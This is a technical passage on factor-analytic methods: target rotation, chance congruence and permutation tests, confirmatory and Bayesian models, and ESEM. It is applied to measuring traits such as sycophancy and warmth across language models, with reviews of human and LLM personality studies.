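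*Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* reports simulations with 18 items, three factors and samples of 300. The method recovered the true loadings better than varimax and two other standard rotations, especially when items had cross-loadings. But it used a perfect table of similarities in that comparison, and its error grew as the table became noisier. The current version also requires uncorrelated factors. On answers from 19,718 people to a Big Five questionnaire, the method scored .699 on an index of agreement between wording and loadings, against .663 for varimax. The rotation maximises that index, so the higher score alone does not show that the factors are better.

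Semantic factor analysis goes further and factors the table of text similarities itself, without using any answers. The resulting loadings could serve as a target. *semanticfa* tests the approach on 50 Big Five items and compares the factors with those from 874,434 human respondents. Each text factor's φ with its best human match ranged from .92 for openness to .52 for agreeableness, well below the .85 threshold for fair similarity. Two of the five text factors mixed most of the extraversion items with five agreeableness items.

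Reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait, cause particular trouble for text embeddings. People answer "I often flatter users" and "I never flatter users" in opposite ways, but the two sentences share most of their words. In the Big Five items, pairs from the same trait with opposite keying had an average text similarity of .58, almost the same as the .57 for pairs from different traits. Reversing the sign of the embeddings of reverse-keyed items did not improve agreement with human answers.

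For language models, a close match to a text-based target would also be weaker evidence of a trait than for people. A model that has learned from text may answer two statements alike mainly because they use similar words. An embedding model has learned word similarity from much the same kind of text, and the one in *semanticfa* is built on a large language model. A target from the embeddings could therefore fit the answers well even if the language models had no stable trait of sycophancy.

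Correlations between people's answers also follow the wording of the items. *semanticfa* cites surveys about organisations in which text similarity explained 47% to 79% of the variance in these correlations. But people's histories and bodies also link things they describe differently. In a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms that the paper reviews, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the text. An analogous finding for language models would be a factor that joins differently worded items and also predicts what the models do. Until someone finds such a factor, a text-based target is better used to propose a direction than to confirm it.

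### How many zeros, and how wrong can they be?

Myers, Jin and colleagues (2015) studied this question in *Rotation to a Partially Specified Target Matrix in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, using simulated data in which many items had cross-loadings and the analyst knew only part of the structure. They varied the number of specified target entries, the error in those entries, the misfit of the factor model, the number of items per factor, the sample size, and the communalities (the share of each item's variance that the factors explain). They judged the rotated loadings by accuracy (how close they were to the true values on average) and stability (how little they changed from sample to sample).

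Errors in the target had negligible effects on both outcomes, and the number of specified entries had small effects. Target rotation was more accurate but generally less stable than geomin, a popular automatic rotation that favours solutions in which each item has at least one loading near zero. A researcher with only one pool of language models can't rely on better average accuracy, because an unstable method may put the sycophancy axis in the wrong place in that pool.

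Hattori, Zhang and Preacher (2017) found that geomin rotation often has several locally best solutions, and that the best one in a sample may not correspond to the best one in the population. Any comparison with geomin therefore depends partly on which solution the program keeps.

Lorenzo-Seva and Ferrando found larger effects of target error in a simulation based partly on work by Myers and colleagues. The simulation used 20 items, three factors, and samples of 100, 300 or 500, with 500 repetitions per condition. The targets specified between 12 and 30 of the 60 entries as zeros, and in the worst targets about half of those zeros were assigned to loadings of .20 or more. The table gives the mean φ between estimated and true columns.

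| Zeros specified | No refinement | Complete refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | .870 | .971 |
| 18 | .873 | .971 |
| 24 | .923 | .970 |
| 30 | .911 | .968 |
| All conditions | .894 | .970 |

Without refinement, φ correlated −.33 with the percentage of wrong zeros and −.47 with the percentage of small loadings left open. The larger correlation is hard to interpret because, in this design, a target with fewer zeros necessarily leaves more small loadings open. Both results conflict with the negligible effect that Myers and colleagues report. Some of the difference may be due to how severe the errors were, since few analysts would get half of their zeros wrong. But an analyst could realistically specify a bad target for a new trait such as sycophancy in language models.

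Complete refinement almost removed the effect of target errors, with correlations of −.04 and −.06. This helps recover the loadings, but it makes the target less useful for fixing what a factor's name means. When the result hardly depends on the target, the analyst's definition of sycophancy no longer determines the direction of the axis. In one constructed example, Moore and colleagues started from a random target and still arrived at the true loadings. A random target contains no definition of sycophancy, so the name would have to come from reading the items afterwards. An analyst who wants the target to define the factor should refine it sparingly and report every entry that changed.

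### Small samples

Correlated factors are a particular problem in small samples. Even if every item measures only one factor, sampling error produces small cross-loadings, and a rotation program that minimizes them will turn the axes. Beauducel and Hilger measured the effect in 480 simulated conditions, with 1,000 samples in each. They used 3 to 12 factors, 5 or 8 items per factor, average main loadings of .50 or .70, true factor correlations of 0, .25 or .50, and sample sizes of 100 to 500.

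When each item loaded on only one factor, standard target rotation underestimated the factor correlations by .07 on average. In the worst case, with 12 factors, loadings around .50 and 100 respondents, the estimated correlations averaged zero when the true correlations were .50. The loadings were much less affected with three factors. When the items had real cross-loadings whose positive and negative values roughly cancelled out, the method overestimated the factor correlations by .04 on average.

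Beauducel and Hilger's remedy is to average the loadings before rotating. For each factor, they compute the weighted mean loading of the items written for it on every factor, which gives a table with one row per factor. They rotate this table so that each factor's items have an average loading of zero on the other factors, then apply the same T to the full table. Chance cross-loadings in opposite directions cancel in the averages. The bias for pure items fell to −.02, and in the worst case the estimated correlation rose from zero to a little over .20, still less than half its true value.

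Averaging also improved the estimated factor scores. In a subset of conditions with six or nine factors and 100 respondents, they correlated .52 with the true scores after standard target rotation and .60 after averaging. This matters for ranking language models on sycophancy, because a ranking uses the scores, not the loadings.

Beauducel and Hilger also divided the answers of 19,700 people to 20 Big Five items into subsamples of 100. The factor correlations in the 195 usable subsamples typically differed from those in the full sample by .25 with standard target rotation and by .15 with averaging. A table of 25 or 50 language models is smaller than any sample in these tests, and they leave open whether averaging helps at that size. They cite 50 as a recommended minimum for exploratory factor analysis, but say fewer can be enough with high loadings, many items and few factors.

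Averaging does not correct real impurities that all lean the same way. In the six-item example, item 3 leans towards warmth and neither of the other sycophancy items leans away from it, so the sycophancy axis still turns by about 7 degrees. Leaving item 3's entry open is still the better solution here, provided the analyst has read the item closely enough to suspect that it leans towards warmth.

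## Can rotation to a target make unrelated data match?

Rotating loadings towards a target produces some resemblance even when the loadings are unrelated to it. If an analyst rotates loadings from new language models' answers towards an older "sycophancy" column, one of the new columns will look somewhat like it whether or not the new models have such a trait. A high φ is therefore little evidence of a match until the analyst knows how high φ gets by chance.

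### How much resemblance comes free

A column of loadings on p items is a vector in p dimensions. The m factors span an m-dimensional subspace, and rotation can point an axis in any direction within it. If the subspace is randomly oriented relative to the target column, it captures on average m/p of the column's squared length. That share equals φ² for the best available axis, so a typical chance φ is about √(m/p).

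| Factors | 15 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .37 | .26 | .14 |
| 5 | .58 | .41 | .22 |
| 10 | .82 | .58 | .32 |

The chance value rises with the number of factors and falls with the number of items. When there are as many factors as items, rotation can match any target perfectly. With three items per factor, the chance value is .58 however many factors there are.

The values in the table apply when each axis can turn on its own. Keeping the axes at right angles lowers them somewhat, because the best direction for one column may rule out the best direction for another. *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, a 2026 commentary that defends target rotation for comparing samples, says the reason for using orthogonal axes is to avoid overfitting.

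### Guilford's abilities and the five factors

In 1967, the psychologist John Horn rotated random data towards a theoretical target and obtained apparent support for the theory. He and John Knapp later reanalysed the evidence for J. P. Guilford's theory of intelligence, which eventually divided mental abilities into 180 categories. According to the encyclopedia article *J.P. Guilford*, randomly generated models did as well as Guilford's own in a reanalysis. A theory with so many categories needs many factors, and few test batteries can give each factor more than a handful of tests. Chance matches are largest when each factor has so few tests.

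This result removes much of the support that the rotations seemed to give Guilford's theory, but it doesn't refute the theory. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) reanalysed seven of Guilford's data sets using models that the data could contradict. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than the only alternative tested.

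McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996) made a better case for target rotation in *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*. They first ran confirmatory models on 229 adults' answers to a long Big Five questionnaire. The scales came close to the expected five factors, but the models did not fit well. The researchers attributed this partly to the assumptions of confirmatory analysis, and showed that target rotation clearly reproduced the five factors in Chinese and Japanese data.

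The questionnaire has 30 scales for five factors, so the formula gives a chance φ of about .41, far below the usual cutoffs. In 1997, Sampo Paunonen, who co-wrote the paper, published a separate study of chance congruence after orthogonal Procrustes rotation. Factors can still match poorly after target rotation. In *Majestic tigers*, a 2023 study of tiger personality ratings, the three factors from one sample matched those from another with φ values of only .89, .76 and .64.

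McCrae and colleagues had a weaker case when they blamed the confirmatory method. Replication Index's *Evaluating the Structure of the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (2024) reports a CFI of .84 for their best confirmatory model, and shows that a model with cross-loadings and correlated residuals (links between scales that the five factors don't explain) fits four data sets acceptably. But those terms were added over many rounds until the fit was good enough. This is also a search for a match, although requiring the same terms to work in four data sets makes a chance result less likely.

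### The permutation test

A permutation test measures the chance level for the particular questionnaire and target, so the analyst does not have to rely on a formula. It shuffles which item gets which row of loadings:

1. Factor the reference group and the new group separately, with the same items and the same number of factors. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* gives code for this step and the next, using answers from New Zealand and Brazil.
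2. Rotate the new loadings to the reference loadings and compute φ for each factor.
3. Shuffle the rows of the new loading table. Each row stays intact but now belongs to a random item.
4. Rotate the shuffled table to the same target from scratch, and compute φ again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say K = 500, and count the shuffles whose φ equals or exceeds the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(K + 1).

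With 500 shuffles, a result below .05 means that at most 24 of them did as well as the real data. Step 4 has to repeat everything the analyst did to the real loadings, including any matching of columns, reversal of signs or refinement of the target. Otherwise the real solution would have more chances to match than the shuffled ones.

The six-item example of sycophancy and warmth shows how the test works and why six items are too few for it. With the full target of ones and zeros and uncorrelated factors, the real loadings reach an average φ of .98. Because the target treats the three items of a factor alike, only the grouping of the items matters, and six items can form two groups of three in ten ways. After rotation, the nine wrong groupings reach average φ values between .61 and .77, with a maximum of .83 for a single column. The correct grouping has a higher average φ than any of them,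 but a random shuffle produces it one time in ten, so the p-value cannot fall much below .10 however good the match is. Nine items in three groups allow 280 groupings, which is enough for the test to be useful.

Passing the test shows only that the items keep some of their places, so a factor with the wrong name can pass easily.

### Thirty-seven models answering as employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, applied a permutation test to language models that played survey respondents. Their reference data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered questionnaires about their work. Each of 37 models answered as 100 of those employees, using a profile of each person that included details such as age, role and sector but none of their answers. For each questionnaire, they extracted three factors from each model's answers, computed φ against the human factors,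 and repeated the calculation with 500 shuffles of the items.

| Questionnaire | Items | Mean φ | Mean shuffled φ | Models with p < .05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 18 | .828 | .365 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 17 | .859 | .764 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 15 | .802 | .708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 18 | .770 | .730 | 16 of 37 |

On work engagement, ten models had a φ that shuffled items could plausibly produce. The highest of these was .856, just above the threshold for fair similarity. On work performance, all 30 models with a usable factor solution passed the shuffled-item test, and the other seven had no usable solution.

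These figures are not a direct test of Procrustes rotation, because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė greedily matched similar columns and did not rotate the models' loadings to the human ones. The paper doesn't state which rotation, if any, they used when extracting the factors. Target rotation would have raised both the real and the shuffled φ values, but the published numbers don't show which would have risen more. Some of the ten models may have had the human factors on differently rotated axes, in which case target rotation would have revealed the match.

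Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance values for work engagement to its having 17 items and three factors. That can't be the main reason, because work performance has 18 items and three factors and a shuffled φ less than half as large. The likelier cause is that nearly all the engagement loadings are positive. As *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* points out, φ changes when a constant is added to the loadings, so two columns of mostly positive numbers look alike in any order. Without rotation, the average φ over all shuffles of two columns a and b is exactly

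mean(a) · mean(b) / (rms(a) · rms(b))

where rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared loading. Take 18 items, of which six load .70 on a factor and twelve load zero. Two columns like this have an average shuffled φ of .33, close to the .365 for work performance. If the twelve zeros become cross-loadings of .25, the average rises to .78, close to the .764 for work engagement.

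The human data fit this explanation. Cronbach's α, which rises when all the items on a scale go up and down together, was .93 for the whole engagement questionnaire and .72 for the performance one. The language models probably made the problem worse, because they tended to answer as if each questionnaire measured one broad quality. A general factor explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variance in their answers than in people's.

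So a φ inside the shuffled range does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are noise. Shuffling leaves a general factor almost unchanged, and a model could have the same broad dimension of engagement as people while failing to separate vigour, dedication and absorption, the three parts the scale is supposed to measure. That would still be a failure for someone who wants to tell sycophancy from warmth.

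### What happens to .85 and .95

The usual cutoffs come from two studies, published in 1977 and 2006, in which people experienced in factor analysis judged how similar pairs of factors looked. The cutoffs were not meant to mark the similarity expected by chance. In the Lithuanian data, the .85 cutoff even ranks two questionnaires in the wrong order. Work engagement passes on average and work performance does not, but work performance covers 73% of the distance between its shuffled φ and a perfect 1, compared with only 40% for work engagement.

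A cutoff of .95 would have rejected all ten doubtful models, but also the average model on work performance, where the evidence of a real match is strongest. An analyst needs the shuffled distribution to tell whether the items correspond at all, and still needs a φ near 1 before treating two factors as the same. *East meets West*, which compares a spiritual-motivation questionnaire across countries, found φ above .95 for all three factors in a Polish sample after rotation to American loadings. With 22 items, the formula for random directions gives only .37, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though a shuffle of the actual loadings would be a better check.

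The cutoffs are even less suitable for single items. Some researchers compute φ along an item's row of the loading table to see whether it behaves as expected. *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population* reports row values of .99 for anxiety and .87 for excitement-seeking. With five factors and 30 scales, each row has only five numbers and each column has 30. Before any rotation, the typical absolute value of φ is about .45 for two unrelated rows of five, compared with .18 for two unrelated columns of 30, so .87 is much weaker evidence for a row than for a column.

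### Personas and models' own answers

The ten failures out of 37 are weak evidence about language models that answer as themselves, because each factor solution in the Lithuanian study came from 100 characters played by one model, and those characters differed mostly because of their profiles. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined 20 repeated answers from each character to one statement, "I don't like changes". Each character's answers were nearly identical, with an average standard deviation of 0.21 points on a five-point scale. A character's average answer correlated only .05 with the answer of the person it was based on, but −.72 with the profile's rating of how relevant the changes at work were to that person. Among the real employees, the correlation with that rating was −.14.

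Factors from such data partly reflect the stereotypes a model attaches to a profile. When 25 or 50 models answer without a persona, their answers differ because of their training, and these differences may form clearer or messier factors. The reference also changes, because a researcher tracking sycophancy would compare one set of models with another, not with Lithuanian employees.

The test carries over, and it matters most for factors on which nearly every item loads in the same direction. Contreras's broad "responsiveness" factor is probably one of them. For most of the five factors, shuffled values should be far below the φ that Contreras found between the two halves of the runs, because the selected items load mainly on one factor each. Shuffling items cannot correct for both halves having come from the same models. A comparison between different models, including one that leaves out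 each developer's models in turn, needs its own shuffled baseline.

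## What does a confirmatory model with fixed loadings gain and lose?

Target rotation cannot test the target, because every rotation fits the data equally well. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the analyst builds the expected pattern into the model as fixed loadings, so the data can contradict it.

### More zeros than the directions need

A standard confirmatory model of the six sycophancy and warmth items fixes four more loadings at zero than it needs to set the directions of the factors. These four zeros restrict the covariances, so they worsen the fit if they are wrong. The confirmatory model has 8 degrees of freedom and an exploratory two-factor model has 4, and the difference in χ² between them tests the four extra zeros together. With the 100 items and five factors that Contreras kept, a standard confirmatory model would fix 400 cross-loadings at zero when 20 are enough to set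 the directions, leaving 380 extra restrictions that could be wrong.

The main attraction of this method is that the analyst commits in advance to a statement such as "items 1 to 3 measure sycophancy and nothing else in this questionnaire does", and can't choose a different rotation later if the data contradict it. Fixing item 1's sycophancy loading at 1 is not a comparable commitment, because within one group it only sets the factor's unit.

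### Fixing every loading at its old value

An analyst can go further and fix all the loadings, including the large ones, at values from an earlier study. This is the strongest of the constraints and the most useful for tracking a trait over time. Suppose a laboratory has estimated the loadings, intercepts and item-specific variances of its sycophancy items from one set of language models. When a new model comes out, the laboratory keeps these estimates and computes only the new model's position on the factors. It can't re-estimate the loadings from the new model alone, because one model provides only one row of data and factor analysis needs more than one.

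Researchers with data from many new models can also test whether the old loadings still fit. In the six-item example, fixing all twelve loadings and estimating only the factor variances, the factor covariance and the item-specific variances leaves 12 degrees of freedom instead of 8. The test would miss an equal proportional drop in all the sycophancy loadings, because the factor's variance would absorb the change.

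Fixed loadings also keep later analyses from changing what the factor means. If an analyst estimates the loadings together with other quantities, such as the factor's effect on a behavioural test, an error in one part of the model can alter the estimates in another. Hayes and Usami (2020), in *Factor Score Regression in Connected Measurement Models Containing Cross-Loadings*, study methods that avoid this by fixing the measurement part first. They show that a correction for the error in factor scores still works when items have cross-loadings.

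The drawback is that the old values may be wrong for new models. In the earlier case, item 1's sycophancy loading falls from .80 to .40. A new model that is one standard deviation above average in sycophancy and average in warmth then has expected answers of .40, .70 and .60 to items 1 to 3. Bartlett's method, a standard weighting that favours precise items, still gives item 1 the most weight because it was the best item in the old calibration. The new model therefore gets a sycophancy score of .74 instead of 1. Its six answers would not reveal the error, because the gaps between actual and predicted answers are all below .2 and ordinary item noise is at least three times as large.

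The scoring method matters even when the loadings are right. Another common method, regression scoring, moves each score towards its group's average, and moves it further when the group varies less. Suppose sycophancy has a standard deviation of 1 among older models and 2 among newer ones, and both groups average zero. Answers that score 1 under Bartlett's method would then score about .77 in the older group and .93 in the newer one under regression scoring. To keep the scale unchanged, an analyst must fix the scoring formula as well as the loadings.

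Like rotation to an earlier solution, calibration preserves mistakes in the older factor, so a stable scale can still have the wrong name.

### A softer zero

Bayesian structural equation modelling replaces each exact zero with a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believes about the loading before seeing the data. A common prior for cross-loadings is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance .01. As *Applying SEM, Exploratory SEM, and Bayesian SEM to Personality Assessments* (2024) explains, this means the analyst is 95% sure that the loading lies between −.196 and .196. The main loadings get wide priors, so the data determine them almost entirely.

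Item 3's true warmth loading of .30 is three standard deviations from the centre of that prior. By a rough calculation, the estimate would be little more than .10 with a table of 50 language models, and close to .30 with 1,000 rows. The prior therefore influences the estimate most in small samples, and AI studies usually have few models.

In an analysis of personality answers from 447,500 people, the same paper found that Bayesian models with informative priors were among the best-fitting. This is expected, because they allow cross-loadings that a strict model forbids. Beauducel (2015) warns in *Constraints for non-zero secondary loadings in confirmatory factor analysis* that small-variance priors can hide that a model is wrong, and that the analyst must still search for which cross-loadings to free when they are substantial.

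### What one false zero does

In the six-item example, the true correlation between sycophancy and warmth is 0. Item 3 has covariances of .24, .21 and .18 with the three warmth items because it loads .30 on warmth. A strict confirmatory model fixes that loading at zero, so item 3 can covary with the warmth items only through the correlation between the factors. In the model, the covariance between item 3 and a warmth item is the product of item 3's sycophancy loading, the factor correlation and the warmth item's loading.

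With item 3's sycophancy loading at its true value of .60, the model can reproduce that item's covariances exactly only if the factor correlation is .30/.60 = .50. But items 1 and 2 have no covariance with any warmth item, which requires a correlation of 0. Maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, gives a correlation of .09 if every item has a variance of 1.

| Item | Actual covariances with items 4, 5 and 6 | Covariances in the strict model |
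|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | .06, .05, .04 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | .05, .04, .04 |
| 3 | .24, .21, .18 | .04, .04, .03 |

The strict model misses most of item 3's link to warmth and gives the two pure items a link they don't have. The correlation stays fairly low because item 3 is the weakest of the three sycophancy items and the other two outweigh it. Using item 3 as the only marker gave a correlation of .45, so the strict model distorts the result much less.

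In a very large sample, the strict model would have a CFI of .94 and an RMSEA of .11, which most analysts would regard as a warning. With 200 rows, χ² should average about 27, well above the 15.5 needed to reject the model at the 5% level. But with only 50 rows, it should average about 12.6, so the test would usually miss the false zero.

In a worse case, the test cannot detect the problem at any sample size. Suppose all three sycophancy items also loaded on warmth, at .40, .35 and .30, in the same proportion to their sycophancy loadings. The strict model would then fit perfectly and give a factor correlation of .45, although sycophancy and warmth are unrelated. A confirmatory model cannot distinguish a mixture of two traits from a pure trait if every item contains the mixture in the same proportion, so good fit is evidence only against uneven contamination.

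### Fit is a poor guide to the bias

Konold and Sanders (2023), in *ESEM, CFA, and Somewhere In-Between*, measured the bias across thousands of simulated conditions with two factors. They varied the number of items, the main loadings, the factor correlation, the sample size, and the size, number and sign of the cross-loadings. When the true correlation was 0 and a third of six items had cross-loadings of .30, the strict model's estimate of the correlation was .29 if the main loadings were .80, and .53 if they were .40. Using 24 items instead of six hardly changed these estimates, so a longer questionnaire does not solve the problem if the same share of its items has cross-loadings.

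The direction of the bias depends on the signs of the cross-loadings. Negative cross-loadings produced correlations of −.29 and −.52 in the same conditions. When positive and negative cross-loadings balanced out, the estimated correlation stayed at 0.

Fit indices gave little help in telling biased from unbiased results. About half of the strict models fitted reasonably well by the usual standards, and about 30% of those had correlations that were wrong by more than .30. Among the models with questionable fit, the share was also about 30%. Two of the conditions with six items, two-thirds of them impure, show how far fit and bias can come apart:

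| Main loadings | Cross-loadings | Bias in the factor correlation | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .30, all positive | .89 | .029 |
| .80 | .30, mixed signs | .00 | .326 |

An analyst who went by RMSEA would keep the first model, which makes two unrelated traits look nearly the same, and discard the second, which estimates their relation correctly. The first condition is extreme, because its cross-loadings are almost as large as its main loadings. But even when Hsu, Skidmore and colleagues (2014) fixed cross-loadings of only .07 to .19 at zero in simulated data, the models overestimated both the loadings and the factor covariances.

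Real questionnaires give similar results. Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, fitted a five-factor model to the Big Five ratings of 1,791 American adults. The strict version had a CFI of .845, compared with .969 when every cross-loading was free, and it gave larger estimates for all ten factor correlations. The correlation between neuroticism and agreeableness was close to zero once items could load on several factors. Nobody knows the true correlations in real data, so the comparison alone cannot show which version is right, but the pattern matches the simulations with positive cross-loadings.

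For AI trait factors, this bias could produce a spurious finding. A reported correlation of .50 between sycophancy and warmth across language models might come from how developers train the models, or from a few statements about praise in the sycophancy scale.

### Freeing loadings after a misfit

When a strict model fits badly, programs list modification indices, which estimate how much χ² would fall if the analyst freed a given fixed loading. The analyst can free the loading with the largest index, refit the model and repeat. In the six-item example, this would work in a large sample. Freeing item 3's warmth loading removes all the misfit and brings the correlation back to 0.

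But an analyst who is convinced that item 3 is the purest sycophancy item could instead free the warmth loadings of items 1 and 2. That model also fits perfectly in the population (χ² = 0), with cross-loadings of −.40 and −.35 and a factor correlation of .45. It is the same solution that came from using item 3 as the marker. It needs one more free loading than the correct repair, so a preference for simple models would count against it. The two repairs define sycophancy differently, and the analyst cannot tell from the misfit which definition to use.

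Beauducel shows that a search can also damage a model that already had the right correlations. His example has three factors that correlate .30 and 18 items, each with cross-loadings of .15 or −.15 that balance out. A strict model recovers the correlations almost exactly, at .304. Its fit is imperfect, so he frees the three cross-loadings with the largest modification indices on each factor. The fit improves, but the correlation between the first two factors rises to .62, and some of the new cross-loadings are more than twice their true size.

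He then repeated the exercise with 587 German adults who had answered a long Big Five questionnaire. The strict model fitted very badly, with a CFI of .627, and freeing loadings raised it to .917. In the revised model, two of the six extraversion scales, assertiveness and excitement-seeking, loaded more strongly on agreeableness (negatively) than on extraversion. Freeing loadings had therefore changed the content of the factor still labeled "extraversion".

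Beauducel's alternative lets all cross-loadings vary but requires each factor's cross-loadings to cancel out across the items of every other factor. This model had a CFI of .923, and all six extraversion scales kept their largest loading on extraversion. The requirement is realistic for a long scale whose items have cross-loadings in different directions. It would be false in the six-item example, where item 3 has a positive cross-loading on warmth and no item has a negative one to offset it.

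Each freed loading also removes part of what the analyst committed to in advance, and that commitment was the reason for using the method. Cribbie (2000) notes that such changes follow the data, so they provide no substantive evidence that the model is valid. They can also be unstable, since two samples from the same population may suggest quite different changes. An analyst who frees loadings in one set of language models can restore the test by fitting the revised factor model, unchanged, to another set. Language models from other developers would suit this better than further runs of the same ones.

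### Confirmatory models of language models' answers

Early attempts to fit human trait models to language models' answers mostly failed. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the human five-factor model did not fit the answers language models gave under many personas.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared 365 people with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each model, varying the temperature, which controls how random the output is. One questionnaire was the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of six personality traits.

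The confirmatory model fitted the people's answers poorly, with a CFI of .75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced factor correlations above 1, which is impossible. For GPT-4, the estimation never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which ruled out any factor analysis. When the researchers looked for factors without specifying a pattern in advance, the first factor in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so it may have reflected the statements' wording more than personality.

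Peereboom and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a questionnaire on dark traits such as psychopathy, which people high in honesty-humility tend to lack. GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait items did not share enough variance to justify looking for factors. Yet its averages on the dark-trait and honesty-humility scales correlated negatively, as people's do, though more weakly. A researcher who looked only at these averages could have taken the correlation as evidence that both questionnaires work for GPT-4.

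Each row in this study was a repeated answer from one model, so the factors could describe only how that model's answers varied from run to run. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population of respondents but acknowledge that it may be more like one person. If so, the failures they found are weak evidence about traits that distinguish one language model from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) reports a similar failure, in which none of six language models reproduced the four styles of a humour questionnaire.

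Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, addressed the shortage of models by testing 244 from 49 families. They also chose their items more carefully, checking whether the content of five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. They found that the original human items did not meet their standard but adapted ones could, and they used the best of the five questionnaires. Even so, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and the answers did not reproduce the five factors. Four of them merged, with correlations of .92 or more.

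The 3% figure is a serious problem for any factor meant to rank models, because such a factor has to come from differences between models, and nearly all the variance here came from elsewhere. More careful rotation or better-placed zero loadings would not create differences the questionnaire did not detect.

The merged factors are harder to interpret. If correlations this high come from a model without cross-loadings, the omitted loadings could have inflated them. In one of Konold and Sanders's conditions, with weak main loadings and many positive cross-loadings, a true correlation of .50 was estimated as .96. The four traits may instead really move together in language models because developers train for all of them. Zierahn and colleagues found that training base models to follow instructions moved their scores towards the socially desirable end. A tendency to answer towards one end of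 the scale regardless of the item's content could produce a similar pattern.

### What a rejected model shows

A confirmatory model specifies the number of factors and which items load on each. It sets all other loadings to zero and usually allows no further links between items. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, which repeated runs of one language model are not. Rejection means that at least one of these assumptions is false. In the six-item example, the test rejects the strict model if the sample is large enough, even though both traits exist and five of the six items are pure.

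Human data regularly fail such tests, as the CFIs of .627, .75 and .845 show, but few psychologists conclude that people have no personality traits. So a poor CFI from language models would be weak evidence that they lack traits. Impossible correlations and failed estimation are more serious, because they suggest that the answers contain too little information to separate the intended factors. Zierahn and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than any of these problems against using the Big Five for language models, because it rests on many different models and adapted items. They conclude that Big Five scores in language models do not measure anything equivalent to human personality, and call for instruments developed for language models.

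That conclusion applies to the intended names. A confirmatory model of Contreras's 12 planned dimensions would also have been wrong. A model with the five factors that appeared instead might have come closer, but none of those five was sycophancy, so an analyst who still wants to measure it would have to write purer items for it before fixing any loadings.

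## What does exploratory structural equation modelling add?

Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM) estimates every cross-loading, so it suits questionnaires whose items are too impure for a strict confirmatory model. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced the method in 2009.

Marsh, Muthén and colleagues (2009), in *Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling, Integrating CFA and EFA*, applied ESEM to 30,444 sets of class-average ratings of university teaching. The questionnaire had 35 items and nine intended factors, such as enthusiasm and organisation. A strict confirmatory model had a CFI of .887 and a median factor correlation of .72, so high that the nine scores would be of little use to teachers as separate feedback. With ESEM, the CFI was .961 and the median correlation was about .34.

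### Estimate first, rotate afterwards

The program first fits an unrotated model by maximum likelihood. With m factors, a single solution requires m² restrictions. The program imposes m(m + 1)/2 of these by setting the factor covariance matrix to the identity, and the other m(m − 1)/2 by fixing the loadings above the diagonal at zero in the first m rows of the loading matrix.

In the six-item example of sycophancy and warmth, the program fixes only item 1's loading on the second factor, so the starting solution happens to match the true columns. If item 3 came first in the data file, the program would start from the axes obtained by using item 3 as a marker with uncorrelated factors. The order of the items doesn't affect the final solution, because the next step replaces the starting axes.

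The next step is rotation, usually to a target or by geomin. The program then uses the sampling variances and covariances of the unrotated estimates, calculated in the first step, to get standard errors for the rotated loadings. It usually does this with the delta method, which calculates how much each rotated loading would change if the unrotated ones changed slightly. The calculation must also allow for changes in the rotation, because another sample would lead to slightly different axes. *EFAutilities vignette*, a guide to an R package, also offers the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data. For language models, the analyst should resample whole models together with all their runs.

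Standard errors matter a lot when the pool of models is small. If every item had a variance of 1 and the analyst could observe both factors directly, the loadings would be ordinary regression weights. With 25 language models, the standard error of item 3's warmth loading would then be about √(.55/25) = .15, so its true value of .30 would be barely two standard errors from zero. In a real ESEM, the analyst has to estimate the factors from the answers, which would make the loading even less certain.

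### Covariates and groups

The "structural" part of the name refers to relations between the factors and other variables. An analyst could, for example, regress the factors on a model's generation. The regression weights change with the rotation, just as the loadings do.

Suppose newer models are half a standard deviation warmer than older ones but no more sycophantic. If item 3 marks sycophancy and the factors may correlate, the factor labelled sycophancy also includes warmth with a weight of .45, so generation appears to raise it by .22. These axes fit the data as well as the true ones, so good fit would not support a claim that newer models are more sycophantic. The target has to justify the label, while the standard errors show how precisely the data place the items on the resulting axes.

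To compare groups, the program can estimate one unrotated loading table for all of them and rotate it once, so the rotated loadings are also equal across groups. It fixes the factor variances in the first group only. Marsh and colleagues divided their 13 years of ratings into two periods and required the whole model, including the factor means, to be equal across them. The CFI fell only from .961 to .959. The RMSEA improved from .084 to .070 because the restrictions added 349 degrees of freedom and worsened the fit only slightly.

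In *Testing Measurement Invariance in the Target Rotated Multigroup Exploratory Factor Model*, Dolan, Oort and colleagues (2009) propose similar tests for factors rotated to a target and argue that these tests have clear advantages over congruence measures. One advantage is that the tests can detect an item whose average answer has shifted for reasons unrelated to the factor, which φ cannot do because it uses only loadings.

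### ESEM within CFA

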